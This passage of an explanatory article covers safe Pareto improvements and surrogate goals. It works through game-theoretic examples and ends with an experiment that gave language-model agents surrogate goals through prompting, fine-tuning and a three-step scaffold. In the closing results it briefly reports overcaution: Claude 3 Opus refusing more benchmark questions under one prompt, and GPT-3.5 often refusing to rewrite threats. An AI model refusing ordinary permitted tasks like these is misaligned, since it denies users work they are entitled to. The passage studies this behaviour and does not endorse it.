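| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the structure is the same. The players still act on their own preferences, so their real payoffs must keep this structure, and a collision must remain bad for both. The parliaments, by contrast, could make a clash harmless because only their commissions had to fear it.

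If the second player can't concede, every outcome except a collision has a total payoff of 6, which leaves no surplus to share. The players can still gain by selling an outsider the right to what they save by avoiding a collision. They commit to always acting in a way that produces 6 in total. If both write "dare", they each take the −9 that a collision would have given them and pay the outsider the remaining 24. An outsider who expects this to happen one time in 36, as in the mixed equilibrium, would pay up to 24/36, or 2/3, in advance, and the players keep that money whatever happens.

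Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, with three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments made a safe improvement possible much more often than new utility functions did. Random payoffs are a poor guide to real disputes, but they allow a fair comparison of the two methods.

### Whether safer conflict makes players tougher

The argument for the Demand Game assumes that each parliament sends the same commission that it would have sent without the agreement. But the agreement itself gives both of them a reason not to. Measured by the countries' concrete payoffs, the unarmed game looks like this:

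| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Demanding is now dominant, so a parliament gains by sending a commission that will never back down. If both parliaments do so, each country gets 1. This is worse for Aliceland if Bobbesia would have backed down in the original game, where Aliceland would have got 2. If Aliceland foresees this, it will reject the agreement.

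The businessman faces a similar temptation. If his rival only threatens to burn money, he would do best to tell his agent never to give in, and she would then lose $100 each time she carried out a threat. If his agent must treat both kinds of threat alike, he prefers an agent that always gives in over one that never does only if he expects at least three in ten threats to concern the advertisements. His rival therefore has a reason to keep making the harmful threat some of the time.

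If people keep the agents that bring them good results, and stubbornness has become less harmful to them, they will gradually end up with more stubborn agents, even if nobody plans it. An observer who could read every instruction might not notice the change, because it would be in which agents were chosen to carry out the instructions.

The problem is less serious if the delegate makes all the decisions that matter. Suppose each side in a dispute contracts to pay its lawyer only according to the modified payoffs. A client may then beg his lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer would lose money by complying. The client could still hire a more aggressive lawyer, although he is less likely to do so if one lawyer handles all his business. An agent that changes its own utility function will follow the new one in everything it does afterwards, but the old one will have guided anything it did earlier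 in anticipation of the change.

These replies show that safe improvements can work in some settings. They also show that an improvement is certain, as the definition requires, only if the players choose and instruct their delegates as they would have if no safe improvement were available. This third assumption seems most reasonable in a single dispute where both sides chose their delegates long before, for other reasons.

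When countries are uncertain about each other's payoffs, one that wants to seem unafraid of war might refuse an agreement to make war less harmful, even though the agreement would benefit it. An agent with a surrogate goal might also waste resources protecting it, for instance by campaigning for a law against burning money. And some conflicts benefit outsiders. Two firms could use surrogate goals to avoid a price war, at their customers' expense.

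People may already use safe improvements, as one might expect if they are so useful. For example, two people who shout at each other instead of fighting have replaced a harmful conflict with a milder one, although they may be avoiding a fight only because they fear the police. Baumann wonders whether anger at flag burning works as a surrogate goal for a country's success, but he considers this debatable.

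### Agreeing on one improvement

A game often has several safe improvements, and the players disagree about which is best. Suppose the parliaments could replace war with any of the peaceful outcomes in the Demand Game. Aliceland would like to settle a clash by taking the desert, so that it gets 2 and Bobbesia gets 0. Bobbesia would like the reverse. Both are far better off under either rule than in a war, which gives each −3, but they still have to choose a rule.

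The parliaments could fail to agree, and the original danger would then return. It would return in full with the conditional instructions described above, because if the parliaments wrote different improvements into them, the instructions wouldn't match, and both commissions would demand the desert with an army.

Still, this dispute is easier to settle than the one over the desert. A country that accepts its rival's favourite rule gives up at most 2 if they clash, and gains 3 compared with war. In some games, the players' favourite improvements coincide. In their random games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld treated the choice between improvements as a bargaining problem in which the players play the original game if they disagree. New utility functions tended to produce easier bargaining problems than the other methods did. Payments, the method that most often makes an improvement possible, made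 the bargaining harder because they let the players divide the gains in many more ways.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) deals with players who do assign probabilities to what the others will do. Their programs first work out what they would do by default. If that would be wasteful, programs that recognise each other replace it with an outcome better for both players. The paper calls this renegotiation.

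### Giving language models a surrogate goal

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether AI agents built on language models can treat a harmless threat like a harmful one. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The company threatens to spread damaging rumours about him in the ordinary version, and to burn the same amount of its own money in the surrogate version. A third version of each scenario contains a threat to do something pointless, such as spending money on pineapple pizzas.

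The models had to decide whether to give in to threats, and the researchers sampled 20 answers for each scenario. The researchers first had to adjust the ordinary instructions because some models never gave in, which would have made the test trivial, and others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones.

The simplest method was to explain surrogate goals in a prompt and tell the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples. The researchers used 69 scenarios to train GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as it had answered the corresponding ordinary threats, and 32 to test it.

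The third method, scaffolding, used a program to prompt the model in three separate steps. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat. If so, it rewrote the threat as an ordinary one, then responded to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation. In a variant, the researchers fine-tuned the model for the rewriting step.

The three steps guard against the temptation that the parliaments faced, since a model that knows a threat is harmless may be more willing to refuse. In the last step, the model sees only an ordinary threat, with no mention of surrogate goals, so it will respond as it normally would if the first two steps work perfectly.

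| Method | How closely responses to surrogate threats matched ordinary ones | Change in behaviour when money might burn without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, with written reasoning | Much worse than the other methods | Slightly over 5 percentage points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The last column comes from 1,216 further scenarios in which the agent could stop money from burning but nobody had made a threat. A good surrogate goal should not change the agent's behaviour in these scenarios. With a simple prompt and no written reasoning, behaviour changed by more than 10 points, which Oesterheld and colleagues think would be unacceptable in most circumstances.

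Fine-tuning and the three-step method left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, but the simple prompt altered them. With the prompt, Claude 3 Opus also did much worse on standard tests of general ability, apparently because the model refused more questions, while GPT-4 did as well as before. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these scores. But the three-step method worked poorly with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite threats so often that the researchers got usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

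The results favour the three-step method, which responded to surrogate threats almost as well as fine-tuning did and had fewer side effects. The comparison may not hold for current systems, because the researchers did their fine-tuning in April 2024 and newer models may follow a simple prompt more reliably. The task was also easy in one respect, since the agent could only give in or refuse. A real target might answer hostile advertisements with a campaign of its own, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

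The experiment shows that a model can be made to treat the two kinds of threat alike. It had no live threatener, so it didn't test whether a threatener would believe the model had the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that later studies could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.
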